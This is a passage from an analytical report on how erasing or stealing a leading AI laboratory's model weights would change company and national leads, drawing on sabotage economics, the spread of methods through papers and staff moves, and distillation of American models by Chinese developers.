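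Attacking several laboratories at once is harder than attacking one, but the chances of success aren't independent. Laboratories may share a cloud provider, software or contractors, and a flaw in any of these could expose all of them. Ignoring these shared risks will overestimate the protection a country gets from having several laboratories. In the two-laboratory example, if an attack that succeeds against the leader has a 10% chance of also succeeding against the second laboratory, the expected national loss is about 2.1 months. At 50%, it is almost 3.9 months.

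### Who gains

When an attack hits only the leader, the second laboratory in the same country gains most. In the example, it goes from 1.7 months behind the leader to 4.3 months ahead, and it can sell to the leader's customers while the leader rebuilds. The foreign attacker also gains six months on the leader but is still 5.3 months behind the best model in the world, which now belongs to the second laboratory.

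*Sabotage in contests*, by Chowdhury and Gurtler, surveys economic research on sabotage in other kinds of competition, including sport, war, promotions at work, and political campaigns. It defines sabotage as a deliberate act that uses the saboteur's resources to damage a rival's chance of winning. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) studies lobbyists who can either improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. It concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon because it also benefits contestants who took no part in it. With two contestants, the saboteur gets all the benefit of harming the rival, but with ten, the saboteur makes all the effort and shares the benefit with eight others.

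For an attacker in AI, the relevant number is how many laboratories are ahead of it. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the two ahead of Moonshot, and a Chinese government that wanted Moonshot in first place would have had to stop both. Two is a small number in Konrad's sense, but every other country's developers would have gained as much on Anthropic and OpenAI as Moonshot did, without taking any risk.

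Sabotage could carry a very large risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably work, because a developer can rebuild datacentres or move its training elsewhere. A government would be unlikely to accept that risk to gain 1.7 months, and might not accept it to gain six.

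An attacker may care only about the gap between countries, not about which laboratory is first. In that case, an attack on one laboratory narrows the gap by at most that laboratory's lead over the next one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario, similar to MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage slows AI development everywhere. Erasing one laboratory's weights would do little to slow the whole field, because the frontier would fall back by 1.7 months and then keep advancing at its usual pace.

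The attacker gains far more if it copies the weights before erasing them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a government could always catch up by stealing a competitor's weights, provided it had the skill to use and improve the model. Suppose an attacker seven months behind steals the leader's model, destroys the original, and then progresses at the normal pace. If the leader takes six months to rebuild and has no retained progress, it ends up six months behind the attacker. The lead has changed by 13 months, seven from the theft and six from the erasure. The damage to the country is again limited, because its second laboratory is only 1.7 months behind the attacker.

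The next table compares the three attacks for the same two laboratories. It gives positions at the end of a six-month rebuild with k = 0 and q = 1. The bystander is a developer in a third country that was also seven months behind.

| Attack | Second laboratory | Attacker | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the leader's weights | In first place, 4.3 months ahead of the old leader | 5.3 months behind first place | 5.3 months behind first place |
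| Erases both laboratories' weights | Still 1.7 months behind the leader | 1 month behind first place | 1 month behind first place |
| Steals the leader's weights, then erases them | 1.7 months behind the attacker | In first place | Still 7 months behind first place |

If the attacker destroys the weights without stealing a copy, the bystander gains exactly as much as the attacker. But if the attacker steals a copy first, the bystander gets no closer to first place, because the attacker now has the model that the leader lost. A government that could reach every copy of a laboratory's weights would therefore have a strong reason to steal one before destroying them. It might be unable to, since moving terabytes out of a guarded network unnoticed is harder than deleting them. It might also lack the chips to run the stolen model widely or keep improving it at the normal pace.

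### How far uncertainty changes the answer

Neither G nor R is known, although the examples so far treat them as known numbers. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months on eight private ones. R is even less certain, since nobody appears to have published a rebuild time for a frontier laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the time needed to reach a given level of capability among its open research questions.

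The table below gives the lead after the rebuild for three values of each, with the follower progressing at its normal pace. Each cell shows the lead with no progress retained, then with half retained. Negative numbers mean the follower is ahead.

| Rebuild time | G = 4 months | G = 7 months | G = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 or 2.5 | 4 or 5.5 | 7 or 8.5 |
| 6 months | −2 or 1 | 1 or 4 | 4 or 7 |
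| 12 months | −8 or −2 | −5 or 1 | −2 or 4 |

With no retained progress (k = 0), the developer would stay ahead of the follower in five of the nine combinations and fall behind in four, by as much as eight months. Comparing only averages would miss this spread. If all nine combinations were equally likely, the average lead and the average rebuild would both be seven months, which suggests that the developer and the follower would end up level. Raising k to 0.5, so that the developer retains half its normal progress, would leave it behind in only one case. Adding three months to the original lead instead would leave it behind in two.

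A long rebuild with no retained progress is probably more likely than weighting the outcomes equally would suggest, because one attack could worsen both R and k. An attack that also destroyed training code and records of experiments would lengthen the rebuild and leave the researchers with less to work on.

#### The follower's pace

Small changes in q can also change which developer is ahead. With a lead of seven months, a six-month rebuild and no retained progress, the developer ends one month ahead if the follower keeps its normal pace (q = 1). It ends 0.2 months behind if q is 1.2, and 2.2 months ahead if q is 0.8.

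Both values are plausible. The midpoints of UK AISI's ranges for cyber tasks suggest that open-weight developers narrowed the gap by two and a half months in about a year, a pace (q) of roughly 1.2. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted one executive in July 2026 as saying the gap would soon disappear. Ahmed's November forecast of a wider gap would instead put q below 1.

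#### Jumps and timing

The formula assumes smooth progress, but developers release models in steps, so the lead lost also depends on the date of the attack. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, and that o1 had the second-longest run, at just over three months. Suppose OpenAI had lost each model on its release day, had nothing better in reserve, and had needed six months to rebuild it without improvements. OpenAI would have recovered GPT-4 about six months before its run at the top ended, but would have recovered o1 almost three months after a rival had passed it. If the attack on GPT-4 had come eight months after release, the rebuild would have finished about two months after GPT-4's run ended.

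Followers' lags vary similarly around the average. According to Epoch AI, China's lag ranged from four months to 14, with the maximum just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024. If an American leader had retained no progress, a six-month rebuild would have left it eight months ahead at the maximum lag and two months behind at the minimum.

#### What a month is worth

Very small leads are hard to tell from ties. Epoch AI counts an American and a Chinese model as equal if their scores are within one point, which is a little under a month of progress at the recent pace. A developer still one month ahead after its rebuild would be barely outside that margin, so outsiders might reasonably disagree about whether it had kept first place.

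A month of lead also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. A seven-month lead now amounts to nearly nine points, up from between four and five at the earlier pace. If progress speeds up again while a developer is rebuilding, the formula could give the right number of months but understate how much the follower's model had improved.

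## How methods spread through publications, staff moves and imitation

How quickly methods spread between developers affects both how fast a follower advances while the leader rebuilds (q) and how much progress the leader still makes (k). If rivals got many of their ideas from the leader, they will slow down when its research stalls. If the leader can pick up ideas from its rivals while it rebuilds, its replacement model will be better than the one it lost.

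Developers may learn only a brief idea from one another, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. A recipe is more useful, because it gives the steps, their order and the settings that worked. Practical skill, or tacit knowledge, lets a team notice that a training run is going wrong and know what to try next. People rarely write this knowledge down, so it spreads mostly when staff move between developers.

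Companies in other industries have struggled to keep their plans and methods secret for long. In 1985 the economist Mansfield reported that, among 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries, rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures don't include the time rivals needed to build something with the information. Followers in AI seem to be quicker. Chinese and open-weight developers were roughly six to eight months behind in 2026, including the time they needed to train their models. Either methods in AI leak faster than Mansfield found in manufacturing, or followers discover many of them independently.

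### Papers, code and released models

A published paper can give every competitor a recipe on the same day. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering (DeepSeek, 2025). It released the weights, code and a technical report, under a licence that lets anyone use the model commercially.

The *DeepSeek-R1* technical report (2025) gives the training steps in order. DeepSeek's researchers had already built R1-Zero, which reasoned well but produced output that was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, they collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning as a starting point. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and trained it on those along with material for other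 tasks, such as writing. A last round of reinforcement learning refined the model's reasoning and made it more helpful and less harmful.

A competitor that reads this learns a sequence of steps that worked and a fault to expect, so it can skip some experiments. It still needs its own chips, software and engineers. The released weights save it more time, because it can run the finished model immediately or build on it, but they don't come with instructions for making them.

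The leading closed laboratories often publish their methods late or not at all. Google DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, about seven and a half months after showing what it could do. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model without explaining how to reproduce it. Closed laboratories can read DeepSeek's report but have published no equivalent for DeepSeek to use. If an attack erased a secretive leader's weights, its followers would therefore lose few papers that they could have learned from.

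Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's most notable innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models. If either company had stalled for six months just before one of these discoveries, everyone else might have waited longer for it. But breakthroughs of that size are rare, so a single six-month rebuild after a loss of weights would probably not delay one, and another laboratory might make the discovery first.

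### Imitation without a recipe

Followers can sometimes reproduce a method without detailed instructions. At the end of November 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results at a conference that compares methods for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes from their chemical sequences. Its predictions were far more accurate than anyone else's. DeepMind described the general design but didn't release the details, and a group at the University of Washington set out to match AlphaFold 2.

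Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things that they knew from the conference:

- AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the sequences of related proteins, where earlier systems had used statistics extracted from them.
- It used attention, a technique for relating distant parts of an input to each other.
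- It passed information back and forth between one track for the sequence and another for the distances between its parts.
- It adjusted the positions of atoms in space directly.
- Its developers trained the whole system together, so that errors in the final shape corrected every earlier stage.

That left much to work out. The group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. It first built a two-track system that did considerably better than its earlier method, which had been the next best at the conference. Adding a third track, for positions in space, improved the results again. The new system, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the conference, and beat every other server in the test over the following five weeks. According to GeekWire, the group posted its paper online in June, within about seven months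 of DeepMind's presentation. The journal version came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's paper.

UW Medicine claimed in a press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, that its researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. This was a slight overstatement. On the conference's test proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% for similarity to the true shapes and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a published chart. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain some of the difference, because their chips' memory restricted the size of the models they could try. DeepMind had also reported using several processors for days on individual predictions, whereas RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one processor.

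The ideas from the conference probably saved the group years, because it no longer had to find out whether such a design would work. But the group had built the second-best method in the field, so a less experienced team would presumably have taken longer.

#### Reasoning models after o1

The best-known case in language models began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The announcement gave test scores and charts showing that results improved steadily with more training and more time spent on each problem, but it didn't explain how to build such a model. OpenAI also chose not to show users the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

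Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of R1. The company claimed the preview matched o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September, on two sets of maths problems. The full R1 followed in January, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, using OpenAI's figures for the first three models and Epoch AI's for R1.

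| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 71.5 |

R1 scored higher than o1 on both maths tests and about six points lower on the science questions. Test conditions may have differed slightly, so differences of a few points mean little. But R1 was much closer to o1 than to GPT-4o, the earlier OpenAI model in the comparison.

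Once one laboratory shows that something works, others are willing to put much more effort into it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish insights by how visible they are from outside. A subtle training trick may leave no sign in a model's behaviour, but competitors can easily notice the concept of a reasoning model and work backwards from it.

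DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, because OpenAI had likely finished much of the work on o1 before announcing it. The dates don't prove that DeepSeek was imitating OpenAI, since it may already have been working on similar methods. Some laboratories may have been much quicker. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. This is plausible for a laboratory that already had a strong model and the right software, though a working internal version would still be some way from a finished product.

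Destroying every copy of o1 in October 2024 would have been too late to stop reasoning models from spreading, because competitors already knew that the technique worked and roughly what it involved. OpenAI's researchers would still have known far more, including how to train the model. A developer that loses an unannounced model has an even greater knowledge advantage, because its rivals may not yet know that the result is possible.

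### Staff moves and informal talk

SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, describes job changes as one of the most important ways for information to leave a research company. An engineer who joins a competitor may remember which experiments failed and which settings made training unstable, neither of which usually appears in a paper. The new employer can benefit as soon as the engineer starts work, but it doesn't get the former employer's data or software, or the colleagues who understood the other parts of the system.

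California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes such moves easy by voiding almost all contract clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees from taking confidential files or passing on protected methods, and companies do sue. In September 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets, which OpenAI denied. Even if a court ordered engineers to return files, they would probably still remember what went wrong in the previous year's training runs.

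Epoch AI notes that researchers often leave the best-funded developers for smaller ones, as when OpenAI staff joined the French company Mistral AI, and that others move the opposite way, especially from universities into industry. The richest laboratories probably attract the most talented people, because they pay the most and have the most compute for experiments.

Meta's experience suggests that hiring has limits. In the summer of 2025 the company recruited researchers from several competitors, with very large pay offers, for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also had an enormous supply of chips. But in August 2026 its best model was still about seven months behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Experienced people and abundant compute were not enough to put Meta in first place within a year, although it might have been further behind without them.

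#### Researchers moving between the United States and China

Staff moves probably help Chinese developers less than they help American ones. According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay may be one reason, since junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI's evidence that Chinese researchers prefer to work in the United States is anecdotal, and conditions could change quickly if American immigration policy changed.

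A single researcher returning to China can still bring a great deal of knowledge, and some of it is taken illegally. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure while secretly working with companies in China. But if few people move from American laboratories to Chinese ones, Chinese developers must be keeping up mainly by other means. They can read papers, work backwards from announcements, do their own research, and train on American models' outputs.

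#### Talk between competitors

Engineers also exchange know-how without changing jobs. von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. All ten firms in his sample, the four largest and six others chosen at random, reported trading know-how with other producers, sometimes direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because other managers had told him it didn't trade know-how. Quanex thought it had nothing to learn from the others.

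The engineers shared information selectively. An engineer who was asked for help would judge how valuable the information was, share it if it was useful but not vital, and expect a favour in return. For several years, one firm kept its method for rolling an unusual steel shape secret, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It lost the advantage when its production staff, to the fury of its sales department, explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

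Von Hippel heard that trading know-how was common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals. His evidence doesn't show how much AI researchers trade, but the conditions are similar where they know each other from university, conferences or previous jobs. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Attention, the central idea of the transformer, is short enough to explain in conversation, but the software for training a frontier model is far too long.

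### Why copying a method still takes months

A developer that learns how a competitor built its model still needs time to produce an equivalent one. Epoch AI considers a company that has much less compute than the leaders but learns all of a rival's methods on the day of release. The company would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leaders kept advancing. In practice, it would also need time to find out which methods work on its own systems.

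Imitation seems to leave followers with a lot of research to do themselves. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy everything they needed, most of those experiments would be unnecessary. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the experiments may be attempts to find something new.

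Epoch AI also argues that copying doesn't favour followers as much as people assume, because leaders can copy them too, which is especially easy when followers release their weights and methods. A technique that both sides adopt improves both their models and leaves the gap about the same. However, the article is about whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can close the gap. A leading developer that lost its weights would still have its chips, so it would face the delay of a new training run but not a shortage of compute.

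Some methods also spread too late to matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight may stay valuable for weeks to years, depending on how soon competitors find it themselves or something better replaces it. A leak after six months makes no difference to the gap if the technique gave its owner only a three-month advantage, but it saves competitors two and a half years of searching if they would have needed three years to find the technique themselves.

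#### Secrecy

Laboratories can slow the spread by sharing their methods with fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information their work requires. Their framework has five levels of protection. The first two are close to what careful companies may already do, and the third adds programmes to detect disloyal staff and formal rules for classifying information. The top two could involve government-style vetting, isolated buildings, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of those measures might need a government's help.

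Such measures slow the laboratory's own research, because people who can't talk freely solve problems more slowly. They could also make it harder to recover from an attack. Hundreds of people in an open laboratory may each know much of how the last model was trained, whereas perhaps a dozen people in a strictly compartmentalised one know the whole procedure. If a few of them leave, or if an attacker also erases the few systems that hold the documentation, the laboratory may have to rediscover parts of its own method. A compartmentalised laboratory therefore has more reason to keep an offline backup of its training procedure.

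### The developer after an attack

A developer that has lost its weights temporarily falls behind companies it used to lead, but it can learn from them by reading what they publish, studying their products and hiring their staff. It's also likely to be unusually good at this, because it recently led the field and can judge which ideas are worth trying.

The value of outside ideas during a rebuild depends on how much of a developer's normal progress comes from them. Suppose the share is one third, and the developer's own research runs at half speed during a six-month rebuild. If it can still absorb outside ideas at the usual rate, it progresses at k = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of its normal rate, and loses two months of its lead over a follower moving at normal pace. If it were cut off from outside ideas, k would be only one third, and it would lose four months. The one-third share is a guess,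 since nobody seems to have measured it, but a developer would clearly recover faster in an open research field than in a secretive one.

The larger danger is that staff would leave. Researchers at leading laboratories want to work on the best models, and this developer wouldn't have one for several months. Competitors would certainly try to recruit them. The developer's shares, which make up much of its employees' pay, might also fall as competitors' shares rose.

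Events at OpenAI show how quickly a team might leave. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to employ him and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days, and the mass departure never happened.

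The episode shows that nearly the whole staff of a leading laboratory can organise a move over a weekend, but not how likely they would be to leave after an attack. The employees threatened to leave in order to get a decision reversed. After an attack they would not have that reason, and many might stay out of loyalty or to repair the damage. Microsoft was also an unusual destination. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computing power to run it, so the team could have continued its work with almost no interruption. Staff who left for a competitor after an attack would join teams that already had their own models and methods.

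Losing a few key people could do more harm than losing many at random. If the people who know how to keep a large training run stable left, the rebuild would take longer and the developer would do less other research during it. Suppose departures lengthen the rebuild in the example from six months to seven and lower k from two thirds to one half. The developer then loses 3.5 months of lead instead of two. If most of the leavers join the closest rival and raise its pace by 10%, the developer loses 4.2 months of its lead over that rival.

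The country loses much less of its lead than the company does. In the earlier two-laboratory example, an attack on the leader alone reduced the country's lead over a foreign follower by up to 1.7 months. If the leader's former staff speed up the second laboratory by 10% for seven months, that laboratory ends up 6 months ahead of the follower instead of 5.3, and the country loses only one month. A government that wanted to protect the national lead might therefore not try very hard to keep staff at the attacked company, as long as they stayed in the country.

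## How followers learn from the leader's models

Followers can also learn from the leader's finished model by sending it questions and training their own models on the answers. Unlike papers or newly hired engineers, this source disappears if the leader's model is destroyed, so followers that relied on it would slow down while the leader rebuilt.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the technique distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate as prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

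A developer picks a skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares many prompts that call for it. It sends these to the teacher and records the answers, any actions the teacher takes, such as editing a file, and whatever it can see of the teacher's reasoning. It then filters the answers, for example by discarding programs that fail tests and maths solutions that end in a wrong result. It trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

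Developers also use teacher models to grade a student model's answers or to write new practice tasks. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly harmless processing of existing data, and its benefits as uneven. A developer gains most in skills for which it lacks a full training process.

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the leader's trial and error by training on the answers of the leader's model. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their compute for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

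A follower that learns from the leader's model still has to do some searching itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data is mostly a starting point, and that the large gains in capability come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that's right, a follower that loses access to the leader's model loses a convenient start but keeps the part of its training that adds the most capability.

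### What students learn in experiments

DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the percentage scores Epoch AI compiled. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses to process each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
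| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest scored 13 points below R1 on MATH but 51 points below it on AIME, so an easy test can make a small student look much closer to its teacher than it is.

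Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to estimate from results like these how much compute distillation saves. To reach a given score, a distilled model needed several times less compute in its initial training than an ordinary model on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Ho was suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, but human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

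These examples aren't directly comparable, because one model needed less data and the others were smaller. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but he doubts that it can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

He adds several caveats. A student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably couldn't keep the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. Leading laboratories can withhold their best models from followers altogether. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning.

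OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment relevant to that last caveat, in which the company trained copies of one student model on a teacher's work. Some copies learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while others learned only from what customers normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the students given the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training, but that after further training they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind the others when they had less.

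OpenAI takes this as evidence that hiding the reasoning can limit how much cyber skill a student model acquires. But the result also suggests that a follower with a good reinforcement learning programme can do without much of what the leader hides.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the developers used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

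MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had about 150,000. It asked Claude in some prompts to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and in others to grade answers against criteria. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

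Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, evidently to learn from the newest model available.

Later figures are much larger. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reports that Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the messages Anthropic counted.

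#### The replies

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Ahmed reports that several Chinese laboratories deny relying on the technique. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't appear to have answered the February accusations in any detail. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Anthropic agrees that it's legitimate when developers use it on their own models. Toner says the American companies are complaining about a breach of their terms of service.

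Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't inspect its account records. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own services, so the broad accusation is credible.

The counts measure how much data the companies collected but not how much it helped them. For example, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to attempts in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Most of the 16,000 requests were made on 24 and 25 July, too late to have contributed to Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July. OpenAI also said that the attempts had not necessarily worked.

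### How much of China's position is borrowed

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they did not follow them closely. ChinaTalk calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, learning ideas that spread in other ways, and buying training data a few months after the leaders do, when it is cheaper.

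The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts by comparing compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from compute, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

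80,000 Hours equates the same result to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two descriptions are consistent if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. That fits Ho's "several-fold" saving, but he and IFP both relied on the R1 experiments, so their agreement adds little evidence.

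#### Weaknesses of the estimate

The R1 experiments differ from what Chinese developers do with American models. DeepSeek owned the teacher, could see all of its reasoning, and taught much smaller students. A Chinese developer that distils from Claude sees less of the teacher's reasoning and wants a student that is almost as good.

IFP's method also treats compute as the main reason for the gap. If Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, borrowing from the leader's models explains less of their position. ChinaTalk and Ho both doubt that they do, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and copy their rivals' techniques. Chinese developers could still have a modest advantage in efficiency, which would reduce the borrowed share.

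The answer also depends on the size of the gap. ChinaTalk adds the 6.5 borrowed months to the observed gap of about seven months, but it suspects the true gap is about two months larger because American laboratories hold back their best models for longer. Adding 6.5 months to a nine-month gap gives 15.5 months, more than the 13 predicted from compute. If 13 is right, a nine-month gap leaves only four months for distillation and all other borrowing. IFP itself put the lag at around eight months in an August 2026 report, which would leave five.

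Other estimates are similar but no more precise. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes for distillation and chips could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but it would benefit from the policies it was recommending. An estimate that followers gain four to seven months from distillation seems reasonable, but the true figure could well lie outside that range.

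### How quickly a follower would slow down

The number of borrowed months isn't enough to calculate the follower's pace, q. A follower that has stayed seven months behind for two years has been advancing at the frontier's pace, whether it borrowed nearly everything or nothing. Borrowing keeps it seven months behind instead of 13. If the borrowing stopped, the follower would gradually fall back to 13 months behind, and q depends on how long that would take.

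Suppose B borrowed months run out evenly over T months. The follower then makes only T − B months of progress in that time, so

q = 1 − B/T.

With 6.5 borrowed months, q is about 0.46 if they run out over 12 months and about 0.73 if they run out over 24. With only four borrowed months, q is about 0.67 over 12 months and 0.83 over 24. After that, the follower returns to a pace of 1, but is further behind the leader. These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured T.

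Followers would probably slow down only a little at first, because they would still have the answers they had already collected and the models they had trained on them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains for their country's AI industry with each generation of American models they distil. Many of those developers publish their weights, so the others can train on answers from one company's distilled model. The leader might finish a six-month rebuild before a shortage of new American answers had much effect.

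#### The other teachers

Followers could also keep learning from other companies' models after an attack on one laboratory. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation by Chinese developers, who were evidently already learning from several American companies' models. MiniMax redirected its prompts from one version of Claude to another in only a day, and switching to a different company's model might take little longer for a developer that already had accounts there.

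In the earlier example, the second laboratory was 1.7 months behind the leader. If the best model the follower could learn from were now 1.7 months less advanced, and this eventually set the follower back by the same amount, q would be 0.86 over 12 months and 0.93 over 24. This estimate probably overstates the slowdown, since the follower also makes progress of its own.

The table applies these values to a leader that was seven months ahead and needs six months to rebuild. It shows the lead afterwards if the leader keeps none of its normal progress during the rebuild (k = 0) or half of it (k = 0.5).

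| What the follower loses | Follower's pace (q) | Lead after, k = 0 | Lead after, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because other models teach equally well | 1 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1.7 months, over 12 months | 0.86 | 1.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 6.5 months, over 24 months | 0.73 | 2.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 6.5 months, over 12 months | 0.46 | 4.3 months | 7.3 months |

In the last row, the leader could come back with a slightly longer lead than before the attack. But the bottom two rows apply only if the follower loses access to every frontier model, and erasing one laboratory's weights wouldn't cause that. For an attack on a single laboratory, q should stay near 1, and the attacked developer can expect perhaps an extra month of lead at most.

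The closest American rivals would slow down even less if the leader's model disappeared. They have large reinforcement learning programmes of their own, and the leaders' terms of service forbid them to train competing models on their models' answers.

### Defences and withheld models

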